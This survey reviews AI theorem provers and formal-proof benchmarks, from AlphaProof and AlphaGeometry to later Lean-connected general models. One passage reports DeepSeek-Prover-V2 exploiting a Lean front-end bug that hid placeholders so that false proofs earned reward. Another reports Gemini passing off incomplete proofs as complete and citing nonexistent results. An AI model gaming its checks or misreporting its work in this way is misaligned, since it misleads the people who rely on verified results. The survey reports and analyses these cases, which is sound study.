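Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. A Lean theorem has to state its answer, so the system needed one before it could begin. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model, used Python programs to help generate 500 candidates for each problem, and the correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried to disprove each candidate, spending up to ten minutes on each. For Problem 1, the candidate "all whole numbers" is easy to eliminate, since *α* = 1 and *n* = 2 give a sum of 3, which is odd. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. That problem asks for the smallest possible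 value of a constant, and disproving a wrong value probably requires much of the same work as solving the problem.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind credited AlphaProof with determining the answers. But the later paper explains that a general model proposed candidate answers and AlphaProof eliminated most of the wrong ones.

| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
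| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | – | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | – | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

All three of AlphaProof's solutions required test-time training. The judges gave full marks to these and to AlphaGeometry 2's one solution, for a total of 28 points out of 42. This was the top of the silver range and one point below gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof's solutions alone earned 21 points, which is a bronze-medal score, as Krywko (2025) points out in *DeepMind's latest*.

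Problem 6 was the most impressive of the four. It was the hardest problem of the contest, and only five contestants solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* later described solving a problem of this difficulty as AlphaProof's most notable achievement. Gowers said that finding a non-obvious construction like the program's was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". General models were far behind at first. The best result from the reasoning models tested in Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* was an informal solution to the easiest problem.

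It is generous to compare AlphaProof with human medallists. Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, while AlphaProof used many chips and needed two or three days for each problem it solved. In Wieser's discussion thread, Kevin Buzzard congratulated the team but said that the students would also have solved far more problems if they had been allowed three days.

The results do not reproduce exactly, either. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), one reader asked why the paper's chart of benchmark results marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved when the paper includes AlphaProof's proof of it. Nobody in the thread answered. The benchmark tests used a version of AlphaProof trained similarly to the contest version but separately, and it may have missed a proof that the contest version had found.

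### Proofs that nobody would write

The contest proofs amazed Lean users partly because they were so ugly. Floris van Doorn noticed that the solution to Problem 2 starts with a proof by induction on the number 12, before it has introduced any of the problem's variables. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by proving a base case and showing that each case implies the next. AlphaProof did the entire proof inside the base case. The inductive step was trivial because the statement to be proved was the same as the assumption.

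In the thread, Adam Topaz asked whether the system should get additional rewards for shorter proofs. The scoring rule, which Google DeepMind had not yet published, does favour short proofs but still allows steps like this one. The pointless induction lowers the score by only one point, and the trivial branch doesn't lower it further because only the longest branch counts. The search also stops at the first proof it finds, so it never looks for a shorter one. Myers suggested another possibility, that useless steps might give the system more time to "think", as extra words sometimes do for language models. But AlphaProof's network takes only the current proof state as input when it suggests a tactic, so this could work only if the useless step changed that state in a helpful way.

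Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, took the strange style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mainly by playing against Lean, and much less by reading human proofs. The training figures are consistent with this, since AlphaProof trained on 300,000 human proof steps and attempted millions of statements. A reader may therefore learn very little from one of its proofs.

The proofs can also stop working as Lean changes. A few days after the paper appeared, one user copied a Putnam proof from its supplement and got an error, because the developers had substantially rewritten a tactic the proof used. The proof should still run in the version of Lean that AlphaProof used, but its dense style makes it hard to repair by hand.

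### Cost and scope

Hubert and colleagues say that the training AlphaProof requires is probably beyond most academic research groups, and that taking several days per problem is too slow. Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), called the computing requirements a serious handicap for science because they make the work hard for others to reproduce. He also stressed that putting problems into formal language takes a lot of human expertise.

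AlphaProof is also limited in the kind of mathematics it can do. Contest problems use a fixed stock of concepts, all of which AlphaProof can find in its library or in the problem statement. Research often requires new concepts, and Hubert and colleagues describe moving from solving problems to building theories as a major step still to come. Buzzard argued in 2024 that IMO problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques, whereas in his own area of number theory, mathematicians could not yet even state the interesting conjectures in Lean.

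Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist at the University of Valladolid, made a stronger criticism for Science Media Centre Spain. He said that systems like this succeed by making small changes to exercises in a vast database, and will very probably fail on a problem unlike any of them. This is hard to reconcile with AlphaProof solving Problem 6, a new problem that nearly all the human contestants failed to solve. The combinatorics results fit his criticism better, but unfamiliarity is not the only possible explanation. Combinatorics problems are also unusually hard to express in Lean, as one of the annotators of AlphaProof's contest proofs pointed out, and so are their solutions.

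Morrison thought the system could be useful in research long before it could build theories. Mathematicians often suspect that some small statement is true and would help with a larger problem, but don't know whether proving it is worth the effort. A program that sometimes confirmed such a statement would be valuable even if nobody could understand its proof. Another participant, Luigi Massacci, objected that an average mathematician with a laptop has nothing like Google's computing power, and might have to wait many years for an answer.

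## Translating problems and what a checked proof guarantees

Before AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry can work on an exam problem, a person or another program has to translate it into a formal language, a step called formalisation. Lean experts did this by hand for AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO. Any resulting proof is of the translated problem, so if the translation contains an error, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

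Chervonyi and colleagues consider formalisation much harder than translating between human languages. Formalisation often involves restating the problem in a different form, and sometimes deciding what an ambiguous phrase means.

### A translation that contradicts itself

Problem C6 on the 2011 IMO shortlist concerns an infinite periodic word written with the letters *a* and *b*. Its smallest period, *N*, is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word is called "ubiquitous" if, within the infinite word, each letter appears somewhere directly before it and somewhere directly after it. The task is to prove that at least *n* finite words are ubiquitous.

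An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems in Lean, expressed "smallest period" with two conditions. One says that *N* is a period of the word *W*, and the other rules out anything smaller:

```lean
∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

No word can satisfy this condition, although it looks right. It requires that no natural number below *N* be a period, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0 is a period of every word because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem can be proved without addressing ubiquity. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) prints a model's proof that does this by setting *N*′ to 0 and deriving a contradiction. The same few lines would prove that there are a million ubiquitous words, or none. Lean correctly accepted the proof, since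 it is valid for the statement as written. Requiring *N*′ to be greater than 0 fixes the statement, which CombiBench has since corrected.

Other translation errors only make the problem easier. Problem 6 of the 1983 IMO is to prove an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality.

A translation error can also turn a true theorem into a false one. An exercise in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems, defines one set containing every *a*² + 1 and another containing every *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The claim is that the second set contains all of the first and more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which subtraction stops at zero. With *b* = 1, the formula should give 1 − 4 + 5 = 2, but Lean computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. No other value of *b* gives 2, which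 belongs to the first set because 2 = 1² + 1, so the Lean version of the claim is false.

AlphaProof could still train on statements like these by proving or disproving them, but they don't help someone who wants a particular problem solved.

### How often machines get it right

For AlphaGeometry 2, Chervonyi and colleagues translated several dozen problems into the system's language by hand and gave them to Gemini as examples. Gemini then translated each new problem five times and combined the results in a sixth request. It correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express, and made almost no mistakes on easier problems. The complete system solves 42 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50 from hand-made translations, but could solve at most 33 from Gemini's.

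Duan and colleagues had less success when they used GPT-4o to translate olympiad problems into HAGeo's language for HAGeo-409. Only about half of the problems could be written as a sequence of constructions. Fewer than 20% were translated automatically and passed a numerical test of whether the conclusion held in a drawing. The team revised the rest by hand where the language allowed it.

More recent models do better. *NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 48 problems that the AlphaGeometry team had already translated. Every model received the definitions and rules of the language. In a second test, each also received 54 worked examples. The table gives the percentage of translations counted as correct.

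| Model | Rules only | With 54 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 62.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Grok-3 | 52.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 12.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0 | 23 |

The other four models stayed below 9% in both tests. Examples removed many grammatical errors, such as giving a construction too few points, so part of the difficulty was that the language was unfamiliar. Training smaller models on HAGeo-409 also improved their grammar, but they often produced well-formed statements with the wrong meaning.

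These percentages probably flatter the models somewhat. Xiao and colleagues counted a translation as correct if AlphaGeometry ran it without an error, and as a logical error if the program went five minutes without producing anything new. That catches many false statements. One model, for instance, wrote

```
a b c = r_triangle a b c ? perp a b b c
```

which puts the right angle of a triangle at A and then asks for a proof that it is at B. AlphaGeometry got stuck on it. But a translation that dropped half of the conclusion might run perfectly well, and the test would count it as correct. The 48 problems also come from the collection of 231 mostly easier problems, and Xiao and colleagues left out any that took AlphaGeometry too long. A score of 83% here is therefore not clearly better than AlphaGeometry 2's 75% on IMO problems.

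### Drawing the figure

AlphaGeometry also needs a drawing with numerical coordinates. AlphaGeometry 2 cannot place the points one by one when a point has three or more conditions, such as the incentre I with IA = 2·IB, so it has to find coordinates that satisfy all the conditions together.

Its drawing program begins with a rough layout. It may scatter the points at random or place them in order, using whatever lines and circles it can work out from the conditions. It then treats the coordinates of all the points as one long list of numbers *x* and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, whose main terms are

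∑ *f*(*x*)² + ∑ softplus(*g*(*x*)) + ∑ 1/(|AB|² + *ε*).

The first sum covers exact conditions, each written as *f*(*x*) = 0. For IA = 2·IB, *f* could be the length of IA minus twice the length of IB. The second covers conditions such as the order of points, written as *g*(*x*) < 0. Softplus is a smooth function that stays near zero when *g* is well below zero and grows when *g* is positive. The last sum runs over all pairs of points and keeps them from collapsing onto one another. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero.

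The program works on ten layouts at once, discards those that still violate a condition, and passes the rest to a more precise equation solver. If none succeeds, it starts again. It found drawings for 43 of the 44 problems within an hour.

The drawing gives some protection against bad translations. A geometric version of the C6 mistake could not be drawn because its conditions would contradict one another, so the system would fail before trying to prove anything. A false conclusion is harder to catch this way, because Chervonyi and colleagues include the goal among the conditions the drawing must satisfy. If a translation wrongly claimed that every triangle has a right angle at B, the program could draw a right-angled triangle. The engine would still have to derive the goal from the premises, so the mistake should end in a failed search rather than a false proof.

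### What Lean's kernel certifies

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, and the command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem depends on.

The list matters because anyone can add an axiom. If a file declares a claim P as an axiom, a prover can "prove" P by citing it, and the kernel will accept the proof. Automatic checks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 such declarations in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tactic `native_decide` requires users to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, because it accepts the result of running compiled code. A compiler bug can therefore make a false statement provable, and such bugs have already produced proofs of "false".

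The kernel does not check the original problem, which may be wrong before anyone translates it. One ProverBench exercise gives a formula for the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy*, using *u* for *y* − 2*x*. Substituting *u* turns the equation into *u*² − 3*x*² = 1, whose non-negative solutions satisfy *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The exercise swaps *x* and *u* in this formula, an error that even a perfect translation would preserve.

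Defects like these are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checks on 13 versions of five widely used problem sets, about 10,000 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the program could certify a serious defect, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. A problem that appears in several versions is counted each time. Many of the other warnings concern expressions that may be harmless, such as a division with no explicit condition that the divisor isn't zero.

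The defects can raise or lower a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 unprovable statements with certified defects. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, many of the faulty statements were too easy, and correcting them lowered the scores.

Sometimes a suspiciously short proof reveals a mistake in the formal statement. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, found a trivial proof of Problem 124 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and no one had noticed the error until then. MechGeo similarly found that 14 of its 43 geometry translations were false, but did so by disproving them.

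General models can help find errors in formal statements before a prover does. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were correct, so a person still has to read the statements. Joseph Myers suggested that all AI systems attempting a new contest should share one independent set of formal statements, which would also make their results easier to compare.

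### A false step in a geometry proof

AlphaGeometry's engine has no kernel behind it to reject a faulty step.

Duan and colleagues found an example in the proof that the first AlphaGeometry published for Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO, which asks for a proof that three lines meet in a point. By the ninth step, the engine had two equalities between angles:

- ∠OPM = ∠ONM
- ∠ODE = ∠ONE

It concluded that ∠OPM = ∠ODE, though it named these angles using other points on the same lines. This would follow if ∠ONM and ∠ONE were equal, which requires M, N and E to lie on one line. They may well do so in the figure, but the proof needed to derive this and never did.

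Because of the error, Duan and colleagues count 24 solved problems instead of 25. They suggest that a programming mistake may be responsible. They reported the error in December 2025, almost two years after AlphaGeometry's results appeared. The same engine also generated AlphaGeometry's training examples, so some of those may contain false steps too. That would do less damage, since the language model only suggests points.

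The engine is still useful despite one bad step among 25 published proofs, and later systems have solved the same problem. But the error shows that a "verified" geometry proof depends on much more trusted code than a Lean proof does. Safeguards include having people check the proofs, as with HAGeo, and writing them in Lean, as MechGeo does.

### A prover that exploited a flaw in Lean

A small kernel can catch errors only in the proofs that reach it. In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write complete Lean proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) describes training the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each proof that passed verification and 0 for any other. The larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems.

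The smaller model, with only 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems that the larger one had missed. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. They noticed that the smaller model often used library functions about cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, while the larger model's proofs did not.

They printed two of these proofs in an appendix. Within a day of the first posts about the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, that both relied on a tactic called `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. One of them concerns an *n*-by-*n* grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding the results gives 0. The task is to prove that if *a* rows and *b* columns meet only in 1s, then *ab* ≤ *n*. The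 model's proof rewrites *ab* ≤ *n* as the same inequality between cardinals and then calls `apply?`. It never uses the orthogonality of the rows, but the claim is false without it, for example in a grid filled with 1s.

`apply?` helps people search the library for theorems that fit the current goal. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`. The cardinals prevented this warning by causing a mismatch in universe levels, the labels that Lean uses to keep its types in a consistent hierarchy. Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, then dropped the theorem before the kernel could check it. DeepSeek's software received no error or warning, so it counted the proof as correct.

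Jason Rute at first called this a soundness bug. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that the term refers specifically to the kernel, and Rute withdrew it. The fault was in the front end, the part of Lean that processes a user's code before it reaches the kernel.

In a summary for the DeepSeek team, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025), Rute counted at least three affected proofs, the two from the appendix and one from miniF2F. The miniF2F problem was in the validation half of the set, so DeepSeek's main score of 88.9% on the test half probably did not depend on it. Rute also wrote that compiling the whole project would not have revealed the flaw. The tool lean4checker, which runs finished proofs through the kernel again, would not have revealed it either, because there was no finished proof to run. `#print axioms` would have revealed it, but only through an error saying that the theorem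 did not exist.

Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), the second version of DeepSeek's paper corrected the results. *Goedel-Prover-V2* later listed the large model as solving 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. The two proofs in the appendix came from the small model, so they do not explain that difference.

The pattern fits the idea that training taught the small model this trick, though it is hard to be certain. A false proof that earned a reward by luck would make similar proofs more likely, and the cardinal functions were common in one model's output and absent from the other's. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this may be why the small model sometimes beat the large one, and its software bans `apply?` by default. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and warn that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole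 that increases reward". A few bad proofs cannot establish so broad a claim, but they are a good reason to use the strictest checks during training as well as on the final results.

The problem can still affect researchers who use the old version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports another false proof from the small DeepSeek model, of a 1997 Putnam problem. The proof looks like an ordinary induction, but one step tries several tactics in turn and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The proof compiled, and it passed a scan for `sorry` because the word appears nowhere in the code. A check of its axioms found the hidden placeholder.

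## How specialised provers compare with general models

At the start of 2025, specialised provers were far ahead of general models in olympiad geometry. Chervonyi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Thinking, two of the strongest general models of the time, on the IMO-AG-50 benchmark. Neither solved any of the 50 problems, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42. General models reached gold-medal level at the IMO that July, and by the end of 2026 they had settled several famous open problems. Many of the best Lean provers are now general models connected to Lean.

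### The 2025 olympiad

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models solved the same five problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points each, exactly the threshold for gold. Both wrote their proofs in English and kept to the contestants' time limit. The software developer Simon Willison noted that only 6 of the 630 contestants completely solved Problem 6, which both models missed, and that 55 others got partial credit. OpenAI said that it had not optimised its model for the IMO. Google DeepMind had prepared its model somewhat more, with a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general advice on IMO questions.

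Two companies attempted the same problems in Lean. ByteDance used Seed-Geometry for the geometry problem and Seed-Prover, a language model trained to write whole Lean proofs, for the rest. AlphaProof works one tactic at a time, which ByteDance's team considered too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. Seed-Prover first states and proves smaller results, called lemmas, and then uses them in the main proof. Lean checks each lemma separately, so lemmas proved in a failed attempt can help later attempts.

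For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 conjectures. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, one conjecture might be that it is periodic, and another that it never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each conjecture. After several days it has a few thousand proved facts, and it gives the most promising few hundred to the model for the main proof. ByteDance's team found that the facts with the lowest success rates were often the crucial ones.

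Human experts translated every problem. Seed-Geometry then solved Problem 2 in two seconds, and Seed-Prover proved Problems 3, 4 and 5 before the organisers' deadline. Those four solutions are worth 28 points, seven short of gold. Seed-Prover proved Problem 1 after the deadline. Another ByteDance model, Seed1.6-Thinking, proposed answers where a problem asked for one. Seed-Prover also proved 121 of 155 older IMO problems, including 7 of the 14 in combinatorics, AlphaProof's weakest subject.

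Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the six 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean. It combines a Lean proof search with a language model that drafts an argument in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas. For geometry, it uses a solver called Yuclid. In *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers pointed out that the input file in the company's video seemed to include the answers. Including the answer can make a problem much easier, because the prover only has to show that it is right.

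Provers and general models solved about the same number of problems in 2025. But the general models worked from the official wording and finished within the exam time, while ByteDance's prover needed people to translate the problems and took several days.

### Full marks in 2026

RedNote's language model dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's system Celia both scored 42 on the 2026 IMO problems. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the test strictly excluded human intervention and that it sent the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading.

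Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported that each scored 42 points. These scores are unofficial, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. The scores are credible, though, because other teams have since produced machine-checked proofs of all six problems.

Axiom Math's AxiomProver was one of the systems that proved all six problems in Lean. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) did the same with general models that anyone can pay to use. Their system, also called h1, is a fairly simple program that connects a model to Lean. It used Axiom Math's formal versions of the problems, so it did not have to translate them. The models dated from before the contest. The table shows the average cost per problem. Humanfia is another simple system of this kind.

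| System | Problems proved in Lean | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | 6 of 6 | Not reported |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 6 | $54.37 |
| Humanfia with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | $21.23 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 6 | About $8 |

Proofs in ordinary language can be much cheaper than the proofs in the table, but unlike those, they need a grader. In *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reports its test of DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model with open weights. The model scored 30 points, one above the gold boundary, for 12 cents. Each problem is worth seven points, so a score of 30 means at least one solution was incomplete, and someone had to read the solutions to find out which.

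### How the newest provers are built

H1 repeats three steps:

1. The model receives a Lean file that states the theorem but has no proof. It edits the file, and Lean compiles every edit and returns the errors and the remaining goals. The model can also search Mathlib and test fragments of a proof.
2. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate program compares the result with the original statement and rejects any placeholder or added axiom.
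3. If the proof fails, a language model condenses the work so far into notes about what it has proved and which approaches failed. The next round starts with these notes and the current file.

The process continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. The instructions tell the model not to give up just because a problem is open. Some successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of notes, 95 hours of work or 7,124 lines of proof.

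Other provers add more structure. Goedel-Architect plans a set of interdependent lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a general coding agent that can consult other models, including one that works out proofs in ordinary language. AxiomProver is a group of cooperating agents that accepts problems in ordinary language. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), it translates the problem into Lean and then develops a proof, which has taken roughly 24 hours for some open problems.

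These systems are less specialised than AlphaProof. In h1, only the connection to Lean is specialised, and the same model could write a letter or a web page. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) instead classifies systems by their training. On this view, Aristotle, AxiomProver and a later version of Seed-Prover are specialised because they depend on large amounts of training for formal mathematics, while Numina-Lean-Agent uses Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 unmodified. But AxiomProver can read a problem in English, which AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof cannot.

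Results from the 2025 Putnam competition show how much time and money these designs require. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver, which received the problems as the exam began, solved 8 of the 12 within the exam time and the other four in the following days. The first three took between 110 and 185 minutes each, and one proof of 2,054 lines took 518 minutes. Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 on a budget of about $1,800, including $1,000 for problem A5, where its designers replaced the usual method with one that splits the work among several agents. Moalla and colleagues later solved all 12 with GPT-5.2 alone for $565, including $82 for A5, without a special procedure.

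Expert knowledge of Lean still matters in a simple system, but developers now apply it to the tools around the model. AxProverBase, an earlier simple prover, makes the model rewrite the entire proof after each round of errors. With the same model and a budget of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69. Invalid library imports caused over 40% of AxProverBase's failed compilations. h1 prevents this mistake by importing all of Mathlib in advance.

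Stopping rules also affect how many problems a system solves. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems with its own tools and 73 with h1's tools. The complete h1 solved 83 with the same model, partly because it never lets the model stop after a rejected proof.

### AlphaProof as part of a larger system

Some of AlphaProof's developers have combined it with general models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a case that used three Google DeepMind systems in sequence. AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by repeated variation and selection, found a general construction for a geometric problem. Deep Think, a general model, proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean.

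*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, a system for open problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof outline in Lean, with some steps missing, and can call AlphaProof to fill them in. A shared database stores the outlines. A cheaper model compares them in pairs, and the results give each outline a chess-style rating. New attempts usually start from highly rated outlines.

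The system solved nine of 353 open problems from a list associated with Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence.

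Erdős Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9. Let *B* be the corresponding set for base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16. Every number from 0 to 61 is the sum of a number in *A* and a number in *B*, but 62 and 63 are not, because 3⁴ = 81 and 4³ = 64 are fairly close together. Sums that use only smaller powers are at most 40 + 21 = 61, and sums that include 64, 81 or any larger power are at least 64.

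The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to *N*, however large *N* becomes. They do not. The proof takes larger and larger pairs of nearly equal powers of 3 and 4, and shows that the gaps near them eventually push the share below any fixed level.

In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues print, Gemini, a general model, broke the problem into lemmas for AlphaProof, a specialised prover, to prove. Gemini first gave the answer "no" and wrote an outline with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the main one. Gemini then split that lemma into smaller ones, including the existence of nearly equal powers and the size of the gaps. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

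### The same problems without AlphaProof

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested whether the full system was necessary. They ran a basic loop, in which Gemini edits a proof and Lean returns the errors, on the same nine Erdős problems. The loop solved all nine without AlphaProof or the shared database. The full system was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, but it cost about twice as much as the simpler designs on the other problems in the cost comparison. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

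This comparison probably favours the full system, because it uses only the nine problems that the full system had already solved. A basic loop run on all 353 might have solved some that the full system missed. The costs also exclude the 344 problems that the full system failed to solve. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the complicated design because, when they planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems. They attribute the simple loops' improvement since then to better language models and to Lean's error messages, and expect the full system's remaining advantage to shrink.

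General models also tended to present incomplete proofs as complete when they could not solve a problem. In the best failed attempts, Gemini often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite explicit instructions not to. In other attempts it cited "established" results that did not exist. A busy reader might accept such a proof in English, but in Lean the missing steps remain visible as placeholders.

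*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the 492 sequence conjectures to newer general models with little more than a command line, a text editor and some mathematical software. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. The average cost was $10 per settled conjecture, about the same as the AlphaProof Nexus team's estimate for its own system. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent design made a difference on a subset of 100 conjectures.

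One of the conjectures, made by Zhi-Wei Sun in 2013, concerns the smallest *m* for which the numbers 2ᵏ − *k*, with *k* running from 1 to *m*, leave every possible remainder on division by *n*. Sun conjectured that *m* is always less than 2(*p* − 1), where *p* is the *n*th prime. A general model disproved this with the counterexample *n* = 550,172, at a cost of $56. For this *n*, *m* is at least 17,135,927, while Sun's bound is at most 17,135,926.

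The two totals are not strictly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after the version of Gemini in AlphaProof Nexus, so part of the gap comes from using a newer model. Experts had reviewed the translations of AlphaProof Nexus's 44 conjectures, while Adamczewski did not check the 147 for mistranslations. A second proof checker reduced the 147 to 144. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, so a high score does not mean a model can solve well-studied problems.

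Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with the full AlphaProof Nexus on six of the Erdős problems, with both systems using Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of them, a single long attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for AlphaProof Nexus. On the sixth, Problem 125, all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean ran out of time, so AlphaProof Nexus kept its advantage on the problem where AlphaProof had helped most.

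The next table adds results from other problem sets. Leanstral 1.5 is a Lean prover from the French company Mistral, and Aleph Prover is a more elaborate system from Logical Intelligence.

| Problem set | Specialised or elaborate system | General model in a simple loop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | AlphaProof: 50 | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 64; GPT-5.6 Sol: 78 |
| FATE-X, 100 advanced algebra problems | Leanstral 1.5: 34 | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 43; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90 |
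| PutnamBench, 672 problems | Aleph Prover: 672, at about $74 each | GPT-5.5: 672, at about $18 each |
| 492 sequence conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus: 44 | Claude Opus 4.8: 147 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash matched AlphaProof's 50 research conjectures with a spending limit of less than 30 cents per problem. General models may have read the published solutions to some of these problems during training, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much this helped. But prior exposure to solutions cannot explain the results on the 2026 IMO or on open problems.

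AlphaProof was probably far more expensive per problem than the 2026 IMO proofs, which cost as little as $8 each. Tsoukalas and colleagues put its cost in their project at $60 for 27.5 hours on one TPU, or about $2.20 an hour. At that price, the 50 TPU-days per problem in one of AlphaProof's earlier tests would cost about $2,600, though this figure is rough because the chips were different.

### What general models have proved since

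In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a central problem in discrete geometry. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours to solve it.

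On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad collection of further results from an internal general model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI published Lean versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous prediction about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November, again with AI.

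Researchers have also continued to use specialised provers, often doing part of the work themselves. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* describes an October result about Dedekind zeta functions, which extend the function in the Riemann hypothesis to other number systems. The company's mathematicians proved that none of these functions has a zero in a certain narrow band, and AxiomProver formalised the proof. The next day, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used the result to make a major advance on a problem about prime numbers that goes back to Emil Artin. In another October paper, AxiomProver was asked to formalise and improve a recent theorem about the Collatz conjecture, and it developed the improvement without human help.

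Formalising a research paper can be harder for a prover than solving a contest problem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in about 27,000 lines of Lean. A general model had found one of the original proofs on its own. The team also tried the prover Aristotle on both papers, and it failed after tens of hours.

### Where specialised provers keep an advantage

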